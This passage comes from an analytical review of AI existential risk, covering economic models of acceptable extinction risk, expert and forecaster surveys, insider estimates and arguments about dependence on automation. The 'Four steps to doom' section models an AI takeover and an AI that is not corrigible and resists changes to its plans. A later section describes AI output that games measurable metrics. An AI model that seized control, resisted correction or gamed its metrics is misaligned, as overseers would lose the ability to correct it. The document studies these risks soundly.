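Jones then supposes that success brings infinite consumption at once. If θ is 1 or less, utility also becomes infinite, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. At θ = 2, the limit on acceptable risk rises only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because people today already have six-sevenths of the maximum utility in this model and infinite consumption can add only the other seventh. Ordinary growth would supply part of that gain anyway, which at Jones's discount rate halves the advantage of infinite consumption to one-fourteenth, or 7.1%. At θ = 3, the limit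 is 2.6%.

Longer lives justify far more risk, because their value has no such ceiling. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years, and that AI might halve this rate. Adding the death rate to a 1% discount rate reduces the weight of the future by 2% a year without AI and by 1.5% with it. A constant stream of welfare is then worth a third more (1/0.015 instead of 1/0.02), which by itself would justify a 25% risk of extinction. With growth of 10% as well, the highest acceptable risk is 29% at θ = 2 and 26.5% at θ = 3.

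The contrast is much larger if the planner gives more weight to future people. Suppose the combined rate without AI is 0.55% a year. At θ = 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future the planner values more. But if AI also cuts the death rate by half a percentage point, the combined rate falls to 0.05% and the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

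Much of that 91% comes from counting extra people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean the population grows faster forever. In another of his examples, the number of births each year is fixed and lives last 200 years instead of 100, so the population doubles. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting should then accept a 50% risk of extinction. A planner who looked only at the average welfare of the people alive in each year would count the longer lives as no gain.

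Jones's method, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten. Jones acknowledges that rejecting this equivalence could lead to lower limits. Growiec and Prettner give as a reason to reject it that children can replace people who die in ordinary ways, but nobody can replace humanity. They still use the standard calculation, and suggest changing the discount rate to account for extra fear of extinction.

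### Four steps to doom

Growiec and Prettner break Jones's single probability of disaster into four. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work without human help.

1. Transformative AI arrives within the period considered, with probability p₁.
2. If it arrives, an AI takeover follows, with probability p₂.
3. If AI takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start, with probability p₃.
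4. If its goals are good at first, it is not corrigible, with probability p₄. This means that it cannot correct them when circumstances change or a mistake comes to light.

The chance of doom is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The first term covers AI that is misaligned at the takeover. The second covers AI that goes wrong later, for example because rapid growth damages the climate and the system resists any change to its plans. "Doom" means extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

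If every probability is 0.5, p(doom) is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. If p₁ is 1, p₂ is 0.8 and the other two are 0.1, p(doom) is about 15%. But the chance of an AI that takes over and stays benevolent, p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), is 6% in the first of these invented cases and 65% in the second. A planner might reasonably reject the first gamble and accept the second, so p(doom) alone is not enough to decide.

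Growiec and Prettner expect the benevolent AI to bring explosive growth because computers and robots can multiply faster than people. As long as people remain essential, they limit output, and lasting growth depends on inventions that make each of them more productive. Once machines can do everything, output can grow about as fast as companies add machines, perhaps 20% to 30% a year. This forecast assumes that energy and materials never run short, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is a reason to doubt that.

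### Why one limit is 39.7% and another 0.00058%

Suppose growth is 10% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, and the discount rate is 1%. Growiec and Prettner calculate that the planner should accept up to a 39.7% chance of immediate extinction at θ = 1, but only up to a 0.00058% chance at θ = 2.

Both figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive. At θ = 2 their utility is then 1 − 1/47,000, or about 99.998% of the maximum. Added up over the whole future at a 1% discount rate, the greatest possible total is 1/0.01, or 100. The total at a growth rate g falls short of this by

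1 / (47,000 × (0.01 + g))

which is 0.00077 for growth of 1.75% and 0.00019 for growth of 10%. Faster growth therefore adds about 0.00058 to a total of nearly 100, and the planner should risk no more than 0.00058% of it. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 0.00077%.

The conclusion thus depends heavily on how far above subsistence people already are, and a ratio of 47,000 is not believable. Jones puts the average American's consumption at about $40,000 a year, so that ratio would mean a person could survive on 85 cents a year. With a more realistic ratio of 40, the limit at θ = 2 would be 0.68%, more than a thousand times higher.

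Jones avoids the problem by adding a constant to the utility formula, chosen so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. The table applies his scale to the example above.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth in their model | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
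| 1 | 39.7% | 11 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.17% | 430 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.00058% | 47,000 | 3.9% |

At θ = 2, Growiec and Prettner in effect value one year of an average American's life at nearly $2 billion, and nobody behaves as if it were worth that much. The same problem affects the case they consider most realistic, with θ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%. They find a maximum acceptable risk of 0.28% in that case, but on Jones's scale it would be about 16%. Both papers show that the acceptable risk falls as θ rises, but neither shows that people with ordinary attitudes to risk should refuse transformative AI unless it is almost perfectly safe.

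### Patience and delayed disasters

Growiec and Prettner find that a more patient planner accepts more risk when θ = 1. For growth of 10%, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% raises the acceptable risk from 19.5% to 39.7%, because the extra wealth comes mostly in the distant future, which a patient planner gives more weight. They describe this as the general pattern, but their own table shows the reverse at θ = 1.5, where lowering the rate from 3% to 0.2% cuts the acceptable risk by more than half. Utility has a ceiling in that case, and ordinary growth eventually brings people almost as close to it as explosive growth does, so a patient planner can wait.

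The discount rate matters even more when the disaster comes late. In their preferred case, the planner should accept AI that is certain to kill everyone, as long as this happens at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3% annual discount rate, everything after that date carries only 0.28% of the total weight, the same as the immediate risk of extinction the planner would accept. With log utility, a delay of 42 years would be enough. Anyone who thinks people in the twenty-third century matter as much as we do should reject this conclusion and the use of a 3% discount rate for decisions about extinction.

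Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that grow with the economy, such as those from pollution or weapons. If the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, constant growth makes extinction certain eventually, and faster growth brings it closer. In their preferred case, the planner should refuse AI even if the link between consumption and risk is as weak as the calculation's precision allows. This result assumes that the AI never spends any of the new wealth on reducing the danger.

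### Whether explosive growth requires a takeover

In Growiec and Prettner's model, explosive growth requires an AI takeover. They argue that all production depends partly on decisions by managers, politicians and generals. If machines did everything else thousands of times faster, production would still have to wait for these people, so growth could become explosive only if AI made their decisions too. Competition would push companies and states to hand these decisions to AI, because any that kept slow human decision makers would fall behind.

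The conclusion does not follow from the need for speed. Human decisions hold up production only if more output requires more of them. A factory's owners can set its purpose and budget once a year whether it makes a thousand cars or a million. People could similarly leave millions of daily choices to AI and keep a few slow ones, such as which laws it must obey and whether to switch it off. They could reverse this delegation, unlike a takeover. Growiec and Prettner themselves report that automating research alone would be enough for a singularity, and automated laboratories do not seem to require people to give up control of the army.

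Their point about competition is stronger, but it is a prediction about how people will behave. A government that could limit competition might keep both control and much of the growth, though it is unclear whether people could still use that control after years of relying on AI.

The assumption also affects the numbers. The four-step tree has a branch in which transformative AI arrives, people stay in control and growth is somewhat faster than today. In the welfare calculations, however, the alternative to a takeover always grows at 1.75%, as if AI had no effect on growth. Faster growth under human control would lower the acceptable risk of a takeover. With log utility and a 1% discount rate, if AI under human control could bring growth of 5%, the acceptable risk of a takeover that brings growth of 10% would fall from 39.7% to about 24%.

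A different omission makes their limits too low. They mention that AI might cure diseases, but they count this only as reducing the risk of extinction from other causes, such as asteroids and pandemics, which they consider very small. In Jones's model, the gain comes from preventing ordinary deaths, which are far more likely than extinction from those causes. Whether to count this gain depends on whether the planner cares about the people who die or only about humanity surviving.

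### How much safety is worth

If nobody can stop the development of AI, the planner can still pay to make it safer. Assuming log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, Growiec and Prettner estimate that removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. Removing a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction after fifty years would still be worth a quarter of consumption. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal", and contrast these sums with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

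Giving up 87.5% of consumption is a smaller sacrifice in an economy that grows by 30% a year. Consumption falls to an eighth, but growth makes up the loss in about seven years, so the sacrifice is roughly equivalent to becoming very rich seven years later. The figure is of little use in deciding what a government should spend out of today's income. The calculation also assumes that the spending eliminates the danger, but nobody knows how much alignment research would reduce it.

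In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that the right amount is at least 1% of national output a year in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. The amount depends on how effective the spending would be. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. Jones also draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country in effect gave up about 4% of its output to fight a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

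This conclusion is more robust than any of the limits on acceptable risk. It does not depend on how utility behaves at very high levels of wealth, and people can agree on it even if they disagree about whether to build transformative AI at all.

### Households that lose while the economy grows

The planner in these models gives everyone the same consumption, so growth makes everyone richer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) instead separates ordinary households from the owners of private AI companies. In its main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the households' share, which leaves them 25% poorer. In a larger singularity, total consumption rises tenfold but the households' share falls to a twentieth of its previous level, so their consumption falls by half.

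Households could protect themselves against losing their wages by owning the machines, but founders and early investors hold much of the valuable stock, and some of the companies that will matter don't exist yet. Households can buy only publicly traded AI shares, which pay off when wages disappear. In the model, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity makes investors pay about twice as much per dollar of dividends for AI shares as for other shares.

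The government could also tax the owners and give the money to households. Such transfers usually waste some of the money, but a singularity could make the waste affordable. If households had 70% of total consumption before the larger singularity, the government takes 30% of what the owners consume afterwards, and 27% of the revenue is lost, households end up with 3.5 times their original consumption. Without the transfer, they would have half their original consumption. In the smaller singularity, the same tax leaves them only about 5% better off than before.

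Applying Jones's scale to this model shows that the acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on how the gains are distributed. At θ = 2, utility falls from 6 to 5 for households that lose half their consumption, so they should refuse the singularity even with no risk of extinction. With the transfer, their utility rises to 6.7, and they should accept a risk of up to about 11%, ignoring later growth. A government that wants support for risky AI would therefore have to promise credibly to share the proceeds. The model assumes that the government could still tax the owners after they had become vastly richer than everyone else.

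The paper also needs careful handling because AI agents wrote nearly everything after the preface, working from an outline and a set of tests supplied by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In the preface, Chen warns that one of the paper's main results is wrong as written. According to that result, households unable to insure themselves may block AI development even when the winners could compensate the losers. Chen says this is true only if the model leaves out extinction. The arithmetic of transfers does not depend on that result.

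### What counts as welfare, and whose

Consumption is a doubtful measure of how well people live. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that AI systems will produce more than people can check. Companies would then have reason to sell work that scores well on whatever they can measure but does not give people what they wanted. The result could be a "Hollow Economy", with enormous output and little real benefit. In that case, growth of 10% or 30% a year would greatly overstate how much better off AI had made people.

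Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects that models built on consumption or survival leave out health, relationships, meaning and control over one's own life. Ruan would assess each of these separately and would not let wealth make up for a serious loss of any of them. This is closer to how many people think about a good life, but Ruan deliberately gives no formula, so the theory can't be used to calculate how much extinction risk is acceptable.

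Growiec and Prettner's model gives self-government no value of its own. If AI takes over and governs well forever, the model counts this as the best possible outcome, even though people have permanently lost control of their future. If AI takes over, pursues its own goals and leaves people alive but powerless, the model counts this as doom. The formula also doesn't allow for lives worse than death, so it can never rank a future full of suffering below extinction.

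Even a planner who cares only about consumption has to decide how to combine different people's welfare. Growiec and Prettner describe three possibilities for an AI that takes over with good intentions. If it maximises total welfare, it may create a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. If it maximises average welfare, it may keep the population small, by birth control or by killing. If it maximises the welfare of the worst-off person, it will redistribute until everyone has the same. Many people would dislike each result, so an AI could be aligned with humanity in principle and still do things that a large part of humanity considers terrible.

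All the models value a world without people at zero. Someone who regards AI systems as humanity's heirs, and thinks their lives would have value, would accept more risk. If a world with only AI had half the value of a successful human future, every limit on acceptable risk would double, and Jones's 7.1% limit for infinite consumption would rise to about 14%. Someone who thinks machines can't feel anything has no reason to make this adjustment.

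### The planner who does not exist

Both papers treat the risk as fixed, although safety research could reduce it. Jones remarks that it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling, and only then to apply a calculation like his. Deciding when to proceed, which Bostrom's models address, therefore comes before deciding whether to accept the risk that remains.

The models also use θ to represent both how willing people are to gamble and how willing they are to accept less now for more later. A cautious person can be patient or impatient, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a better model would separate these traits. They are also unsure whether a value of θ estimated from individual choices can describe how much humanity should risk.

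The most important thing these models omit is who would actually make the decision. Growiec and Prettner write that it will probably be a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, not a planner. They suspect that these people are unusually willing to accept existential risk, and that competition may make even the cautious ones feel forced to gamble. In Jones's model, by contrast, rich people with θ above 1 are less willing than others to accept the risk, because they gain the least from further consumption. A billionaire who wants to build transformative AI quickly must therefore care about something other than consumption, believe the risk is small, expect a longer life, or fear that a rival will build it first, none of which would improve the gamble for people who have no say in it.

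## What surveyed experts and forecasters expect

Applying the economists' limits on acceptable risk requires knowing how likely the good and bad outcomes are. Nobody can calculate these probabilities, so researchers ask for estimates from people who study or build AI and from forecasters with good track records.

### What AI researchers answer

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

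In one question, respondents estimated how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined this question with two variants, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 round, the 1,321 researchers who received this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

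The median doubled in a year, but opinion probably moved much less, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Only 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher, so a slightly more optimistic sample would have had a median below 10%.

The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers give very high figures. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.6%. A reader who thinks all five are equally likely to be right should use the mean, but one who suspects that the 65% was a careless answer has reason to stay closer to the median. News articles sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 5% median from 2023 as the mean.

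### Good on balance, with a chance of extinction

AI Impacts also asks about good outcomes. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results from 2,704 researchers:

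| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (people soon flourish far more than now) | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for instance, extinction) | 5% | 9% |

On average, the researchers gave 52% to the two good outcomes and 27% to the two bad ones, with a third of that 27% going to outcomes as bad as extinction. In this round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome.

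Whether these answers support building such machines depends on how good each outcome would be, so two readers could accept every number in the table and still disagree about what to do. Suppose that life now has a value of 100, as in the earlier example of expected welfare, and that the five outcomes are worth 300, 150, 100, 70 and 0. The mean probabilities then give an expected welfare of about 146, and the machines look well worth building. If the two good outcomes are worth only 110 and 105, expected welfare falls to about 89, and people would be better off without the machines.

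*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a much smaller survey, from about 2013, in which experts also gave good outcomes an average probability of 52%. The figure was 41% among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 60% among a group of the most-cited AI researchers.

### The effect of wording

In 2023, researchers gave an average probability of 9% to an "extremely bad" outcome but 16.2% to extinction or severe disempowerment. This is odd, because only the first question asked them to assume that machines will surpass people at everything. Some researchers may think that severe disempowerment need not be extremely bad, or that weaker AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. But the format of the questions probably matters too. Dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds people of the other four, while a question about extinction alone focuses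 them on it.

*Scientific American*'s *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the question's framing promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that it assigns variants of the question at random, and that all three produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one particular wording. But every variant mentions extinction, so the comparison cannot show what people would say without that prompt.

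In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. That is compatible with thinking that a disaster has a 10% chance, since people may still worry more about things that are already happening. In the latest AI Impacts survey, which asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of researchers thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

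Questions about dates give a stronger reason to distrust the exact figures. In the latest round, researchers expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job, so the dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years in the previous round. Researchers evidently do not have a settled forecast for these dates, and there is little reason to think they have a more settled one for extinction.

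They are also divided over how fast AI should progress. When asked which global pace of progress over five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

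### Who answers

Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may be unusually worried. In the latest round, about 760 people, or 51% of those who answered, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If everyone else invited would have given a lower chance, the share among all those invited would be only 4%.

Such an extreme bias is unlikely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that the researchers left the subject out of the 2016 invitation so that people with strong views would be no more likely to reply. They also compared 406 respondents with 399 people who had not replied, and found no demographic difference large enough to cause a serious bias. The response rate in that round was 21%, about twice that of the latest round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that people who replied to a separate survey in 2019 were more often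 academics, and had somewhat less-cited work, than people who did not. Neither comparison can detect a difference in opinion between people who are otherwise alike.

Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, attendees answered a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

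The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. It may therefore miss many of the people who know the newest systems best.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute includes superforecasters in its studies, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. In its 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity debated the risks for months. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debates did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

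In spring 2026, the institute asked its current panel about a less extreme event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr, a Greek news site that carried a Bloomberg article on the results, gives these medians:

| AI kills at least 10% of people by | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

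The experts' estimate for 2100 is about twice the superforecasters'. In 2022, experts gave a similar event a 12% chance and superforecasters gave it about 2%, a sixfold difference. The 2022 panel had different experts, so the smaller gap does not show that anyone became more optimistic.

These results are lower than those of AI Impacts, but the questions differ. AI Impacts sets no date and includes permanent disempowerment, which could happen without any deaths. The institute asks only about deaths within a fixed period. A researcher could, without contradiction, give a 10% probability to extinction or disempowerment at any time and 5% to mass death before 2100.

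Surveys can differ even more in what they count as a "catastrophe". NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports a 2026 survey of 272 experts associated with the MIT AI Risk Initiative, who estimated a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI that acquires dangerous capabilities. That is about seventy times the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% for the same year. But the MIT survey counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people.

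Even a clearly worded forecast can be misreported. The institute sometimes asks panel members to predict one another's judgements, because nobody can yet check the event itself. In one case, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected it after a reader complained, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The two statements are very different, because the answer would still be 23% if every expert were certain that progress would be moderate and that 23% of the panel would misjudge it as rapid.

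### Why experts disagree

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that one camp sees AI as a tool people can control, while the other sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek resources. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that experts disagree partly because some have had less exposure to the arguments.

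That may be true, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Familiarity with an argument also doesn't show that it is correct. Most people who know a great deal about astrology believe in it, but their belief isn't evidence for astrology. Field's result does suggest that many low estimates come from people who haven't considered the case for high ones. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament heard the arguments at length and remained unconvinced.

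### What people inside the companies say

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several well-known researchers then gave their own estimates of the risk of human extinction:

| Person | Estimate | Period | Condition |
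|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None stated | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Ten years | None stated |

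*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that such estimates rest on different assumptions. Someone can put the chance at 70% if nobody regulates AI and still think the overall chance is much lower. News reports often lose these details. Hubinger spoke of the next ten years, but a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) said "this decade", which had little more than four years left. Others gave no number. According to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

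Growiec and Prettner report that company leaders Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had earlier given estimates of about 10% to 25% in interviews. They also cite an estimate of 0% from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field.

All of these figures record what informed people believe, but nobody derived them from past cases or from a calculation that others could repeat. Hinton said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" when he offered his 10%, in an interview that International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes.

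Testimony can still be good evidence if the witnesses know something others do not. Employees of these companies can study models before release and see how carefully colleagues handle them. Common Dreams reports that Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. So far this is one employee's impression, but it would be important if a survey of staff confirmed it.

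The people who speak in public are also a biased sample. Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risks. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented.

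Employees may have a financial motive too, since saying that AI could end the world also implies that it is enormously powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers were right to be suspicious because an AI company pays her. Coxon is less likely to have this motive because he gave up his job, though people who resign over a danger are probably more pessimistic than those who stay.

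The insiders are far more pessimistic than the forecasting panel. Hubinger's probability of human extinction within ten years is more than five times the median expert's probability that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050. Inside knowledge could explain this, but the insiders could also have persuaded one another, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

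*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes earlier surveys and articles about them, so the models' agreement adds almost nothing to what people had already written.

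### Testing a forecast of extinction

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A 10% estimate of extinction risk fails this test on its own, because humanity would probably survive whether the true risk was 10% or 0.1%. Weather forecasters can show that it rains on about a tenth of the days when they predict a 10% chance of rain, but human extinction has no comparable set of repeated cases.

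Rewards for accuracy make matters worse. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk is 10% and loses points equal to the square of the error. An answer of p costs p² if people survive and (1 − p)² if they die out. The expected loss is then

0.9p² + 0.1(1 − p)²

which is smallest when p is 10%, so honesty is the best policy. But after extinction nobody is left to lose points. The forecaster cares only about 0.9p², which is smallest when p is zero. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, are probably too optimistic for this reason. Its users nevertheless gave a mean probability of 9% in February 2025 that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100. Asking about the death of a tenth of humanity reduces the problem, because most people could survive to see the score. Surveys without rewards avoid it altogether, but their respondents lose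 nothing by answering carelessly.

Researchers can check forecasts of the steps that might lead to a disaster, and in these the experts have underestimated how fast AI would advance. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. In 2024, the date was 2042, so the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 18 in only eight years. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

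The superforecasters' general record is therefore a weak reason to prefer their judgement on AI. But people who underestimate progress don't necessarily underestimate danger, since faster progress could also bring better defences and cures. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members to assume rapid progress, both optimists and pessimists roughly doubled their probability of catastrophe. If the median estimates also doubled, the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 would rise to about 10% for the experts and 5% for the superforecasters. The optimists and pessimists also agreed that the risk would be considerably lower if AI improved slowly enough for society to adapt.

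## Arguments about depending on machines that people cannot do without

Most forecasts of catastrophe are about deaths, but people could survive and live comfortably yet still lose control of their societies because they had come to depend on AI. Writers have warned of this for more than a century, but they have used "dependence" to mean at least four conditions that need different remedies.

### Four kinds of dependence

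Take a city's electricity grid, where software now balances supply and demand and human operators watch from a control room.

- Practical need means that people would suffer badly if the machine stopped. A grid may have so many solar panels and batteries that no human team could ever balance it by hand. The city then can't do without the software, but the operators have lost no skill they once had. They could still cause chaos by going on strike, and they still decide which districts lose power in a shortage.
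- Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. On a simpler grid, the operators may forget how to balance the load after years of watching software do it. If a neighbouring company could take over within the hour, the city doesn't need the software. The operators also keep their bargaining power if only they can repair the lines, and they can still overrule the software.
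- Loss of bargaining power means that people can no longer get better terms by threatening to withhold something. If the company could run the grid just as well without its operators, a strike would achieve nothing. This could happen to operators who are as skilled as ever, who could replace the software tomorrow, and whom the law still puts in charge of blackouts.
- Loss of authority means that people no longer make or overrule the decisions. A council might let the software choose which districts lose power, with no appeal, even though the operators could choose just as well, the city could manage without the software, and a strike would still hurt.

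One kind of dependence can lead to another. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. People then lose the expertise they need to contest the AI's decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. The cycle is plausible, but a city could interrupt it, for example by paying operators to practise or by keeping a right of appeal.

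### From Forster to Kaczynski

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation. Engineers still tend it, but nobody understands more than a part of it. When the apparatus that repairs the Machine starts to fail, the music jars and the air turns foul, and people get used to each new fault. Then the Machine stops, and the people underground die. Forster's characters have lost the skill to live without the Machine, but a human committee still issues the decrees.

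Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people in the United States, argued in his 1995 manifesto that people who depend on machines could also lose authority to them. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but thought his reasoning deserved an answer. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that sensationalists had seized on the quotation, although Joy worried mainly about destructive technologies that copy themselves. A response to the essay in *The Invisible Future* accepts that Joy is "clearly no Luddite" and compares him to Einstein and Oppenheimer, who understood nuclear technology deeply and warned about it.

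In Kaczynski's passage, the machines don't seize power and people don't knowingly surrender it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines come to make better decisions than people in more and more areas.
2. People let machines make those decisions because the results are better.
3. The decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make.
4. People depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".
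5. So people have no practical choice but to accept whatever the machines decide.

Kaczynski also considered the possibility that a small elite would keep control of the machines, which raises separate problems.

The second step is easy to believe, because people may delegate even when they would rather not. Growiec and Prettner give the example of military drones. A drone that waits for human approval reacts more slowly, and an enemy can jam its link to the operator, so armies have a strong incentive to let it act alone. The third step is already true of some systems, such as the software that routes internet traffic.

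The last step is the weakest because it doesn't follow from the fourth. A city can't live without electricity, but it can dismiss its power company or buy different software. People can usually reject one decision without switching off the whole system. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if nobody can change or replace one part while the rest keeps running, and if people can't tell good decisions from bad ones.

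The premise about judgement is harder to dismiss. People can judge surgeons by their patients' survival rates without understanding surgery, but only if the results appear soon and someone independent counts them. If software running a power grid saved money by neglecting repairs, and this caused blackouts only twenty years later, its record would look excellent until then.

### Why watching a machine is hard

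In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people may be unable to supervise a machine that does their old job. She wrote about process industries such as chemical manufacturing, and also used examples from aircraft. Designers often automate because they think human operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult.

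Suppose the grid software handles every ordinary day and returns control to the operator when a storm has knocked out several lines. The operator then needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than operators did before automation. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An operator who is out of practice also finds it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

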